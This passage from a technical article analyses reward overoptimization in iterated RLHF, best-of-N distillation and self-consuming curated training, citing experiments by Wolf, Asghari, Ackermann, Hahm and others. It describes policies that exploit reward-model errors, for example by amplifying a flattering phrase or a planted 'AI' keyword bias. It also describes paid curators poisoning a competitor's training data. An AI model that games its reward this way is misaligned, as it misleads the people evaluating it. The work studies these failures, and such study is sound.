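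Part of their remedy is a second penalty, measured from the original model. A short calculation shows why this works in the ideal case. Suppose the current policy is the starting policy multiplied by exp(t × proxy reward), and call t the tilt. With a penalty of β toward the last policy and β₀ toward the original, one round changes the tilt to

(βt + 1) / (β + β₀)

With β = 1 and β₀ = 0.2, the tilt rises from 0 to 0.83, 1.53 and then 2.11, and levels off at 5. The limit is always 1/β₀, the tilt that one round with only the fixed penalty would produce. The moving penalty affects only how quickly the policy approaches that limit.

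### What the BOND experiments measured

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy and the reward model were both versions of T5, an older Google language model. In the repeated runs, the policy learned to imitate the best of 2 or 4 samples from an anchor, a saved copy of itself that the researchers replaced with the current policy every 1,000 steps. They compared these runs with single distillations of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16.

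In the single distillations, proxy reward stopped rising, sooner for smaller N. In the repeated runs it kept rising, faster with best-of-4 than with best-of-2. When the researchers plotted the log percentile of proxy reward against the KL divergence from the starting policy, the repeated and single runs followed essentially the same curve, as the identity predicts. This suggests that distillation was accurate enough for the identity to hold approximately over the tested range.

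J-BOND is the practical version of the method. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor, which is a moving average of the policy's weights. It fine-tunes the policy on the higher-scoring anchor response and applies a penalty of log 16 to the policy's own response if that scores below both anchor responses. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is log 2. This is equivalent to a reward of −log 2, or log 0.5, which is the log of its percentile.

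On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the researchers compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a whole response more or less likely according to its reward. They ran REINFORCE with four KL penalties from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL than any of these runs, and J-BOND's KL from the starting policy grew linearly. Perfect rounds of best-of-2 would also make KL grow almost linearly, since each round after the first few adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

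According to the paper, one advantage of J-BOND is that the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength in advance. But the developer still has to choose when to stop, because proxy reward keeps rising as long as training continues. The training curves all show the reward model's score, its percentiles or KL, so they would not show whether a run had gone well past its gold-reward peak. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1, and reports good benchmark results for them. These results suggest that those runs stopped at a reasonable point, but they give little evidence about what further rounds would have done.

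Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their objective is harder to exploit than an ordinary reward. It depends only on how responses rank, and it discourages bad responses more than it encourages exceptional ones. Using ranks protects against a few enormous scores, because the margin by which a response beats the others doesn't matter. It does not help when the reward model ranks a bad response first. That mistake matters more with every round, because the equivalent n keeps growing.

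### Where the rounds lead

With enough rounds, only the responses with the highest proxy reward remain. In the five-output example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the proxy ranks output e highest, though its true reward is only 0.1. Successive rounds of best-of-2 raise the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.48, 0.62 and 0.68, then lower it to 0.63, 0.49 and 0.35. After ten rounds it is 0.10, because the policy outputs e almost every time.

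Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, describe this end point as the equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy to maximize the logarithm of the probability that its responses score at least as high as the other's. Repeated best-of-N converges to a policy from which neither player gains by switching. The same policy also solves the simpler game in which players maximize the plain win rate, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. But wins are determined by the reward model's scores, so the policy can still be a bad one.

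The paper also analyzes a version in which each new policy blends the best-of-N policy, the current policy and the starting policy. It proves that this version converges to an equilibrium of the same game with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. At that equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting policy times p^(1/β), where p is its percentile among the final policy's responses.

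How much protection this gives depends on β. If responses never repeat, the blended rounds always produce a best-of-n policy for some n, which need not be a whole number, and the algorithm's formula shows how n changes. For β above 1, it settles at

n = β/(β − 1)

so β = 1.25 leads to the best-of-5 policy however many rounds follow. If β is 1 or less, n keeps growing, and the process ends near the top-scoring responses anyway. A fixed penalty on raw proxy reward always stops the tilt at 1/β₀. Here the reward depends on the current policy's percentiles, so a response has to score ever higher to keep the same rank, and a weak anchor cannot stop the escalation.

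*Self-consuming* training has the same result without an explicit reward model. People choose among a model's outputs, and the next model trains on a dataset of their choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users request a larger version of the one they like, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only those enlarged pictures.

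In their model, a curator sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward), so the curator doesn't always pick the highest-reward one. This rule extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly. As K grows, the result of t rounds approaches that of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 1/t, even though no step directly maximizes reward.

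For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(reward) by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(reward) / maximum of exp(reward)

The average cannot exceed the maximum, so the total of all these gains is finite. The variance must therefore shrink to zero, and the average reaches the maximum. For example, suppose half the outputs have exp(reward) = 1, half have exp(reward) = 2, and K = 2. A curator who sees one of each picks the higher-reward output two times in three. The share of higher-reward outputs rises from 50% to 58% and then 66%, and reaches 98% after ten rounds. The first round raises the average by 0.083, more than the guaranteed 0.0625.

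If the starting model gives the best outputs a positive probability, the process converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. The probability of all other outputs falls to zero, even for those that score only slightly lower. When a reward model is used for curation, the best outputs are those with the highest proxy reward.

The researchers illustrated this with a generator of small images trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. With a reward for looking like an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, they rewarded images by how confident a classifier was in its prediction, whatever the class. This reward doesn't favor any class directly, yet the class proportions became more and more unequal as the average reward rose. The classifier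 was evidently more confident about some classes than others, and repeated selection amplified this difference into a strong bias.

### Mixing in data from outside the loop

In the same experiment, the class proportions stayed roughly equal when the researchers made two thirds of the training data real images and one third curated ones. The reward still rose at first and then leveled off.

The theory explains why a large share of outside data works. Let λ be the ratio of curated to reference data, where the reference can be real data or samples from the original model. Curation can make any output at most K times as likely as before, because at most K places in the selection are open to it. Suppose no output is currently more than c times as likely as in the reference. After another round, it is at most

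(1 + λKc)/(1 + λ)

times as likely. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), this limit never exceeds 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), no matter how many rounds follow. The KL divergence from the reference therefore stays below the logarithm of that number. With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, no output ever becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as in the reference, and the KL divergence stays below 0.92 nats. Average exp(reward) nevertheless remains above its starting level.

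This guarantee requires reference data to make up more than three quarters of the training set for K = 4, and more than 90% for K = 10. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that above the same threshold the process converges to a single final distribution. Their result allows for curators with different tastes and noisy choices, provided the noise is similar for all outputs. For finite K, it is not known whether the process always converges with less reference data. In the idealized case of infinitely many candidates, much less can be enough.

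Zhao and colleagues also found that, without reference data, an arbitrarily small error in the reward can produce a final distribution that shares no outputs with the correct one. If two responses have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, underrating the first and overrating the second by just over 0.005 each reverses their order, and the process ends with the wrong one. With enough reference data, the effect is proportional to the error. For K = 4 and a reference share of 85%, errors of up to 0.1 can shift at most 3.75% of the probability, even after infinitely many rounds.

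In the example, the instability leads the process to pick an entirely different response, but the loss in true reward is only 0.01. As in a single round, small errors cannot cause a large decline in gold reward, though here they can make the final response unpredictable.

### Curators who are wrong or disagree

Whether a given round raises or lowers gold reward depends on how gold and proxy reward vary together among the current policy's responses. For a large pool of candidates, the change in average gold reward is exactly

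covariance(gold reward, exp(proxy reward)) / average of exp(proxy reward)

The covariance is normally positive under the starting policy because the reward model was trained on comparisons of responses similar to that policy's. It can turn negative as the policy moves to higher proxy rewards. In the invented model with the 0.1u² correction, it turns negative when the average proxy reward passes 4.5. Gold reward peaks when that average is 5, and each round raises the average by 1, so a round that starts above 4.5 ends far enough past the peak to lower gold reward overall. Selecting with the same reward model can therefore raise gold reward in early rounds and lower it in later ones.

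Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, derive a related condition for curators who act in bad faith. In their scenario, a company pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform so that the competitor's next model learns from those outputs. A fraction of the picks follow the attackers' reward, and the rest follow the users' reward. The model still converges to what users like best if the two rewards have a positive covariance in every round. If the covariance is negative, this convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the users' average reward may oscillate or stay below its maximum.

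Wei and Zhang also conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defense. When the covariance is negative, their lower bound on users' reward falls below the reward's level in the real data. A low bound doesn't prove that the reward falls, but the conclusion is plausible. It is also compatible with the stability results, because real data can limit how far selection moves the model without correcting the direction.

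Honest curators with different preferences can prevent the collapse onto one kind of output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which one reward decides a fraction q of the selections and a second reward decides the rest. If each reward clearly prefers its own group of outputs, and neither supports outputs outside the two groups, the model keeps both groups, and the first group's share ends up close to q.

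How close the first group's final share is to q depends on how strongly each reward favors its own group. If each reward scores every output in the other group at least 3 points lower than those in its own, the other group's outputs get at most exp(−3), or about 5%, of the boost its own group gets. With q = 0.5, the first group's final share then lies between 47% and 53%. If the preferences are closer together, the model can still collapse onto a compromise.

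On CIFAR-10, the researchers gave each reward a different favorite class and measured how evenly the outputs were spread over classes. The measure is zero when all images belong to one class and 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common. It was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five. The diversity was partly built in, since each added reward favored a new class. It also depended on the balance between the rewards. With two rewards and q between 0.1 and 0.3, the measure stayed at or below 0.11, so the less common preference had almost no effect.

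Falahati and colleagues present the use of several rewards as protection against the exploitation of a single measure. Their results support this for diversity but don't address overoptimization. Selection still pushes each group of outputs toward the maximum of its own reward, even if the reward is wrong there. As with ensembles, using several rewards doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

### Imperfect distillation and lost diversity

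The identity assumes that each new policy matches its target exactly. Real training has to estimate the target from a few samples, and any errors carry over into the next round.

Some kinds of estimation are easier when each round uses a small N. A method that imitates best-of-N directly has to estimate each response's percentile, then weight the response by that percentile raised to the power N − 1. If a response at the 90th percentile is estimated to be at the 95th, its weight is 6% too high for N = 2 but 125% too high for N = 16. Small samples also cannot distinguish among top responses. Compared with 16 draws from the starting policy, responses at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles will usually both rank first. After four rounds of best-of-4, they are at about the 8th and 77th percentiles of the new policy, and 16 draws are enough to distinguish them easily.

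Fine-tuning on the winning responses pushes the policy to cover everything that best-of-n might return, so a model that cannot match this distribution exactly tends to spread its probability too widely. The opposite KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, favors a narrower set to which the target assigns high probability, and it can reduce the policy's variety. Sessa and colleagues found on XSum that fine-tuning on winning responses alone lagged in proxy reward, and that an equal mixture of the two objectives came closer to the target by both measures. If the policy changes in ways unrelated to reward, as it does under PPO, its KL divergence from the starting policy grows without moving it along the best-of-n curve. Gold reward can then fall for reasons unrelated to the reward model's errors.

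Small samples also affect which of those mistakes training finds. A response with a one-in-a-billion probability on a single prompt would become about a thousand times as likely after five perfect rounds of best-of-4. But a developer who draws 20 samples will almost certainly never see it, so the policy has no direct way to learn it. Training can more easily pick up a habit that appears across many prompts. Suppose 1% of all responses contain a flattering phrase that the reward model always ranks first. Successive rounds of best-of-4 raise the share to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92%. With 10,000 prompts, about 400 of the first round's 40,000 samples contain the phrase, which is enough for the policy to learn it. Repeated distillation is therefore probably better at amplifying a reward model's general biases than at finding its isolated errors.

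The loss of diversity is more severe than one would expect from the KL figures. Five rounds of best-of-4 move the policy only 5.93 nats, but they make a response at the 99th percentile of the starting policy's reward-model scores 28 times rarer, and one at the 90th percentile about 10⁴⁴ times rarer. If the reward model wrongly places a correct answer at the 90th percentile, the policy will effectively never produce it.

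As the policy's outputs become less varied, proxy reward rises more slowly, because selection can only act on the differences that remain. Gold reward may already be well below its peak by then, so a developer could be wrong to read the slowdown as a sign that training has safely converged.

Mathematically, no response's probability reaches zero, so a better reward model could reverse the process. With a few samples per prompt it often can't, because the samples no longer include the responses the new model would prefer. Zhu and colleagues describe the same limit for image models, where the reward has little to reinforce if the model rarely produces a desired behavior, and further training on the model's own outputs can narrow their variety. They suggest training on real examples as well. Developers who retrain the reward model between rounds can also recover the lost responses by starting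 the next round from an earlier policy.

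## Experiments that retrain the reward model each round

If the reward model stays the same, every round pushes the policy toward exploiting the same mistakes in it. If developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses and train a new reward model on them, annotators see the responses that exploited those mistakes and can rate them lower. Gao and colleagues predicted in 2022 how much this would help. When Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment with small models in 2025, retraining reduced overoptimization, but the gains shrank from round to round and depended heavily on whether the policy was reset to its starting point.

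### A prediction from the single-round curve

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to k rounds. Each round uses a new reward model and moves the policy a distance d/k, so the total distance is d. The predicted gold reward is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

which is the single-round formula plus b × d × log k. It is also k times the reward from one round of length d/k:

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

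The formula therefore assumes that every round is as good as the first. With the earlier illustrative coefficients, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, one round peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.48. Four rounds that each stop at this peak reach 3.59 at d = 17.9, while a single round taken to the same distance would end at −1.39.

Gao and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the coefficients a and b stay constant across rounds and that distances are additive. Constant coefficients mean that an improved policy is as easy to improve as the original, and that each new reward model is as accurate around its policy as the first one was.

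The assumption that distances add across rounds comes from PPO runs in which d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. But each of those runs used a single reward model, which kept pushing the policy in the same direction. If each new reward model pushed in an unrelated direction, the KL divergences would probably add instead of the distances. Four rounds of 20 nats each would then leave the policy 80 nats from the start rather than 321. This would change how far the policy moves but not the predicted reward.

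The formula must fail when the number of rounds, k, is large enough. At a fixed total distance, the gold reward it predicts grows without limit as k increases, because the single-round formula has infinite slope at d = 0. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at d = 4.48 can gain more than 6.3, yet the formula predicts a larger gain when k exceeds 430. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail above some maximum k but did not know its value, and they called for experiments with several rounds to check their assumptions.

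### Why new errors help and gains still shrink

A small calculation shows why equal gains are unlikely even in a favorable case. Suppose the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses have a variance of 1, and the proxy adds independent noise that also has a variance of 1. The developer runs five rounds of best-of-4 with perfect distillation and trains a new reward model before each one, so the noise is different every time. If v is the variance of gold reward among the current policy's responses, a round raises average gold reward by

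1.03 × v / √(v + 1)

The best of four draws has a proxy reward that is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation is √(v + 1). A share v/(v + 1) of this gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. The table is only an illustration because it relies on the assumption that gold reward is roughly normal after every round.

| Round | Gold variance before the round | Real share of proxy gain | Gold gain, new noise | Gold gain, same noise |
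|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 43% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 37% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 32% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 28% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

New noise in each round helps because a response that won one round by luck has to be lucky again to win the next. The five gains add up to about 2.5. With the same noise throughout, they would add up to 2.3, the same as the gain from a single best-of-1,024 choice. The gains still shrink from round to round because selection makes the policy's responses more alike in quality while each new reward model is as noisy as the last, so each choice depends more on luck.

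The total improves by only about 10%, and independent noise of this kind never makes gold reward fall. Retraining can help much more with errors that grow as responses get further from the training data. In the earlier invented model, where a response with proxy reward u has an average gold reward of u − 0.1u², raising average proxy reward by 5 in one round raises gold reward by 2.5. If the developer instead retrains after every unit of proxy reward, and the error starts again from zero around the current policy, each unit adds 0.9, for a total of 4.5, and gold reward has no peak. This is optimistic because it assumes that the new reward model correctly scores everything the current policy usually writes and that responses vary as much in later rounds as in the first.

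Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's responses does not fully replace retraining. If a reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, then even with unlimited labels it learns the best approximation for the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

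### Four rounds with small models

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues had used. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for training chat assistants. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps, using a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001, and scored it every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions.

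The experiments used eight random seeds for most configurations and four for one configuration. Each seed took about 35 hours of training on one high-end graphics processor and another 18 hours of scoring with the gold model, which helps explain why the models are so small.

In the first round, gold reward rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. When the researchers reset the policy each round, the fourth round's gold reward stayed positive at those KL values, whichever comparisons they used to train the reward model. With the best configuration, each round reached a higher gold reward at a given KL than the one before, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed.

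For most configurations, the gains flattened after three rounds, and every configuration still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern with larger models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, where they repeatedly retrained a reward model on its own failures. Two rounds gave the best results, and further rounds added little.

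Average scores can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to mean 0 and variance 1 and measured how much the distributions differed. In every round, the difference grew again at high KL, and it grew fastest in the first round. This measure can detect a mismatch but cannot confirm that two reward models agree, because it does not show whether they give high scores to the same responses. If the scores are symmetric around zero, a proxy that ranks every response in reverse order would get a perfect result.

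### Keeping the old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to build the training data for each new reward model: pooling all comparisons so far, drawing a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, and using only the latest 1,000. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest comparisons. Allowing the sample to include the same prompt more than once made little difference.

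Pooling also gives later reward models more data. The fourth is trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the first is trained on 1,000. In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so the first round may be an unusually weak baseline. Wolf and colleagues did not report a one-round run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses, which would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer data. But the runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons in each round still clearly improved on the first round, so the source of the comparisons seems to matter as well as their number.

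The growing dataset may also explain some of the flattening. If peak gold reward follows the √(log M) law of Aouad and colleagues, it increases about 40% as much when going from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons as when going from 1,000 to 2,000. This cannot be the whole explanation, because configurations with a constant amount of data flattened too.

Old comparisons may also keep the reward model from forgetting what it has learned. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), researchers updated a policy and a reward model in turn over two rounds. Leaving out the first round's data made the reward model slightly worse and hurt the policy less, and they suspect forgetting was the cause. A reward model that forgets could stop penalizing a behavior it had learned to penalize, and a later policy could then exploit that behavior again.

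### Combining old and new reward models

A developer who doesn't want to train on an ever larger dataset can keep the old reward models instead. Wolf and colleagues compared using only the newest one with three combinations of all the reward models so far:

- the average of their scores
- the lowest of their scores
- a single model whose weights are the average of theirs

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using only the newest model, and neither matched training on pooled data. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to training on pooled data.

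These ensembles differ from the ones Coste and colleagues built, whose members trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Reward models from different rounds were trained on different responses, so they are less likely to share a mistake. However, the older members were not trained on anything like the latest policy's responses, and by the fourth round they make up three quarters of the weight in an average. Every member must also score every response, so training the policy takes more compute with each round, whereas weight averaging keeps the compute constant.

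### Resetting the policy or carrying it forward

The choice of starting policy made the difference between steady improvement and failure. Wolf and colleagues set the weights at the start of each round by the rule

new start = (1 − η) × last round's start + η × last round's result

where η is 0 for a reset, 1 for carrying the policy forward, and in between for the compromise.

Resetting the policy each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the last result overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A matching set of runs with a reset policy improved every round. Both sets used comparisons sampled from all rounds, so the difference came from the starting policy and its effects on the comparisons.

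The compromise improved steadily on average but did not catch up with the reset runs, and runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. It worked much better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues think it might match or overtake resetting after more rounds, because a policy that is reset every round cannot build on earlier optimization.

They blame the failure of the carried-forward policies on a loss of variety in the responses. After two long rounds of PPO, a policy gives nearly the same kind of response every time, so even with an accurate new reward model, training has few good alternatives to reinforce. New comparisons are also less informative because the two responses in each pair are so similar.

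These runs test what happens when each round continues well past the peak in gold reward. Every round lasted 6,000 steps regardless of gold reward, so the next round started from an overoptimized policy. A developer who stopped near the peak would start the next round from a better and more varied policy. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't reset the policy between rounds.

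### Where the results depart from the formula

The 2022 formula correctly predicts that retraining raises gold reward and makes the decline milder, but it does not describe how this happened. The factor of k in the prediction comes from adding the gains from separate rounds, each starting where the last one ended. In the most successful configuration, the gains don't add up this way because resetting returns the policy to d = 0. After four rounds, the final policy is the result of a single round of optimization against a better reward model. In the formula, the benefit must therefore come from better values of a and b, which Gao and colleagues had assumed would stay constant.

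The distances of carried-forward policies do add up across rounds, and the formula predicts poor results for them if rounds are too long. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a round of 200 nats ends at −0.42 and four of them end at −1.69, which is consistent with the poor results at the end of these rounds. But the formula also predicts that every new round begins with a rise of up to 0.90, and the carried-forward policies showed no such recovery in the third and fourth rounds. The assumption of constant coefficients probably fails here, because a policy with little variety left cannot improve as easily as the original.

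These comparisons are only qualitative because Wolf and colleagues did not fit a and b to their curves. Their rounds were also much longer than the short steps for which the formula predicts the largest benefit. A closer test would start each round from the previous round's policy, stop every round early, and check whether the gains stay equal across rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated retraining would eventually converge. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on responses from the policy optimized against it gives the same reward model again. A known theorem guarantees rapid convergence to a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO can turn a slight change in scores into a very different policy, so the guarantee does not apply. A stable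 reward model can still be wrong, because it only has to be the best fit, among the models that training can produce, to the responses it leads to.

### Larger models with equal numbers of labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested pooled comparisons together with a reset policy on a much larger scale. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 comparisons. A reward model based on the far larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated human annotators. It sampled each choice between responses from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy.

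In each round of their periodic method, the researchers generate about 26,000 pairs of responses with the latest policy, train a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, and train a new policy from the original starting point. With 200,000 comparisons, this gives about eight rounds. They compared this method with a single round that used the same number of comparisons, all between responses from the starting policy. The periodic method had a much higher win rate against the starting policy, which shows that newer comparisons help more than an equal number of old ones. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues lacked this single-round control.

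The study by Asghari and colleagues is weaker evidence about overoptimization. For each policy, they kept the saved version with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, so they compared policies near their peaks and did not measure how steeply quality fell afterward. Their simulated annotator also judged the final policies, so the evaluation counts any mistakes it makes as correct.

### When carrying the policy forward works

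Asghari and colleagues also trained policies continuously, without restarting from the initial policy. After every 64 comparisons, they made small updates to both the reward model and the policy. At first these runs collapsed after some number of batches, as earlier methods of this kind had. Reverting to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but produced a worse policy than the fix they later found.

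The researchers prevented performance from collapsing by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for both responses in each pair. Without the constant, the update changes a response's probability in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this response beats the other. If p is 0.7 for one response, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2. Adding a constant of 0.02, for example, would change these signals to +0.22 and −0.18.

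The constant contains no information about which response is better, and it does not correct the reward model. Its success therefore suggests that the collapse came at least partly from how the updates changed the policy. Some apparent overoptimization in carried-forward runs may be a training problem that better reward models would not solve.

The strongest version also measured the reward model's uncertainty and collected labels for the pairs where it was highest. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a single round with 200,000. Carrying the policy forward can evidently work very well when the reward model changes along with the policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the policy could move hundreds of nats before the next reward model was trained.

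Ackermann and colleagues continued training the same policy through two or three longer stages, using policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They retrained the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy had become more likely to write. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one response in a pair and half as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. They also measured each stage's KL penalty from the latest policy. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model rated the policy's response above the one in the dataset.

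| Task and policy | One reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

In every row, adding a third stage helped less than moving from one reward model to two stages, and in one row it slightly lowered the win rate. Only the first row averages several seeds. In a further test with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as both annotator and judge, the gains did not shrink, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and then to 70.4%.

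The evidence that the new reward models caused the improvement is weaker. In a separate comparison with one seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time and the three-stage method won 71.7%. PPO with the original reward model and only the moving KL penalty won 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain did not require retraining the reward model.

The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights for long responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become 10⁴⁰ times as likely under the current policy then counts only about 10% more. Successive reward models must therefore have trained on nearly the same data, so the results are weak evidence for what new comparisons would achieve.

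### An error that took several rounds to fade

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that new labels do not always correct a mistake quickly. They planted a bias in a 7-billion-parameter policy so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 stood in for human annotators and ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Given two similar responses, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favor the keyword itself.

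In the first round's comparisons, the keyword "AI" appeared only in the preferred response in 41% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.1%. The reward model learned to favor the keyword, and PPO raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then continued for five rounds with pooled comparisons and a reset policy, the combination that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The keyword spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth.

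The delay makes sense given how the comparisons were collected. Each round's new pairs came from the previous round's best policy, which put "AI" in almost every response. Both responses in a pair therefore usually contained the keyword, so the label didn't indicate whether the keyword was good or bad. The new comparisons could only dilute the misleading ones. If none of the added pairs favored the keyword, the misleading share would fall from 41% in the first round to about 14% in the fifth.

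Dilution may not be the full explanation. In another of their tests, best-of-n still amplified the bias when only 5% of the reward model's training pairs favored the keyword, though the remaining pairs in that test came from an ordinary dataset.

Suppressing the keyword also slowed the rise in the policy's win rate in the fifth round. This follows from the design, in which the policy's good responses were the ones that mentioned "AI". Real policies are unlikely to link quality and a bad habit so tightly, but the underlying problem could still occur, because annotators can correct a habit only if some of the responses lack it. One remedy would be to pair the latest policy's responses with an earlier policy's, so that the comparisons include responses with and without the habit.

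### Retraining with best-of-n

All of these experiments optimize the policy with reinforcement learning. No one seems to have published a best-of-n version, in which each round collects new gold labels, retrains the reward model, and distills its best-of-n choices into the policy. So the calculation with new noise is still untested.

The closest experiment is in *West-of-N* (2024), which repeatedly retrained a reward model on its own labels. The method generates up to 64 responses to a prompt and uses the current reward model to pick the best and the worst. It then adds this pair to the training data as if a person had preferred the better one. Human comparisons made up half of the data in every round.

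Over repeated rounds, the reward model lost some of its earlier gains in predicting human choices on held-out comparisons, but the responses it picked under best-of-n kept getting better. The researchers attribute this to training on the policy's own responses, which are the kind the reward model has to judge in best-of-n. They saw no sign of overoptimization with up to 64 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3 nats. These results are encouraging for training on the policy's own responses, but they provide little evidence about whether retraining corrects errors, because a reward model that labels its own data gets no new information about its mistakes.

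## When retraining reinforces the reward model's errors

Retraining the reward model creates a feedback loop, because the policy generates the responses that annotators compare and so influences what the next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that ordinary training doesn't account for this influence, and that losses can then build up over many rounds even when every label is correct. The paper's small simulations show this clearly, but its language-model experiment is weaker evidence. The loop seems to depend on how much data the developer keeps and how flexible the reward model is.

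### The term that ordinary training drops

Gauthier and colleagues treat iterated RLHF as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The policy moves first by producing responses, and the reward model then fits the labels for them. A policy trained to account for this order would maximize its average score after the reward model has learned from its responses. PPO and similar methods instead treat the reward model as fixed.

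The gradient of that later score has two parts. One is the usual policy gradient, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The other comes from the policy's effect on the reward model's future parameters, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. They prove that following both parts is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

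x is a prompt, y is a response, r(x, y) is the score from a reward model trained on the current policy's responses, and r̃(x, y) is the reward that the policy should maximize instead. I(x, y) is a list of the rates at which each reward-model parameter would change if y had more weight in the training data. g is a list of the rates at which the policy's average score rises as each of those parameters increases. The dot means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. The second term is therefore the effect that training the reward model on more responses like y would have on the policy's average score.

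If the reward model overrates a response and the policy writes it more often, the labels will lower its score and usually the scores of similar responses, so the second term is negative. The second term is usually positive for an underrated response.

In one simple case, maximizing the later score is the same as maximizing gold reward. Suppose annotators give each response a number instead of comparing pairs, and the reward model is fitted to those numbers by least squares, with an adjustable constant and no penalty on its parameters. Its average prediction on its training data then equals the average of the annotators' numbers. After retraining, the policy's average score therefore equals its average gold reward, even if the reward model is wrong about many individual responses.

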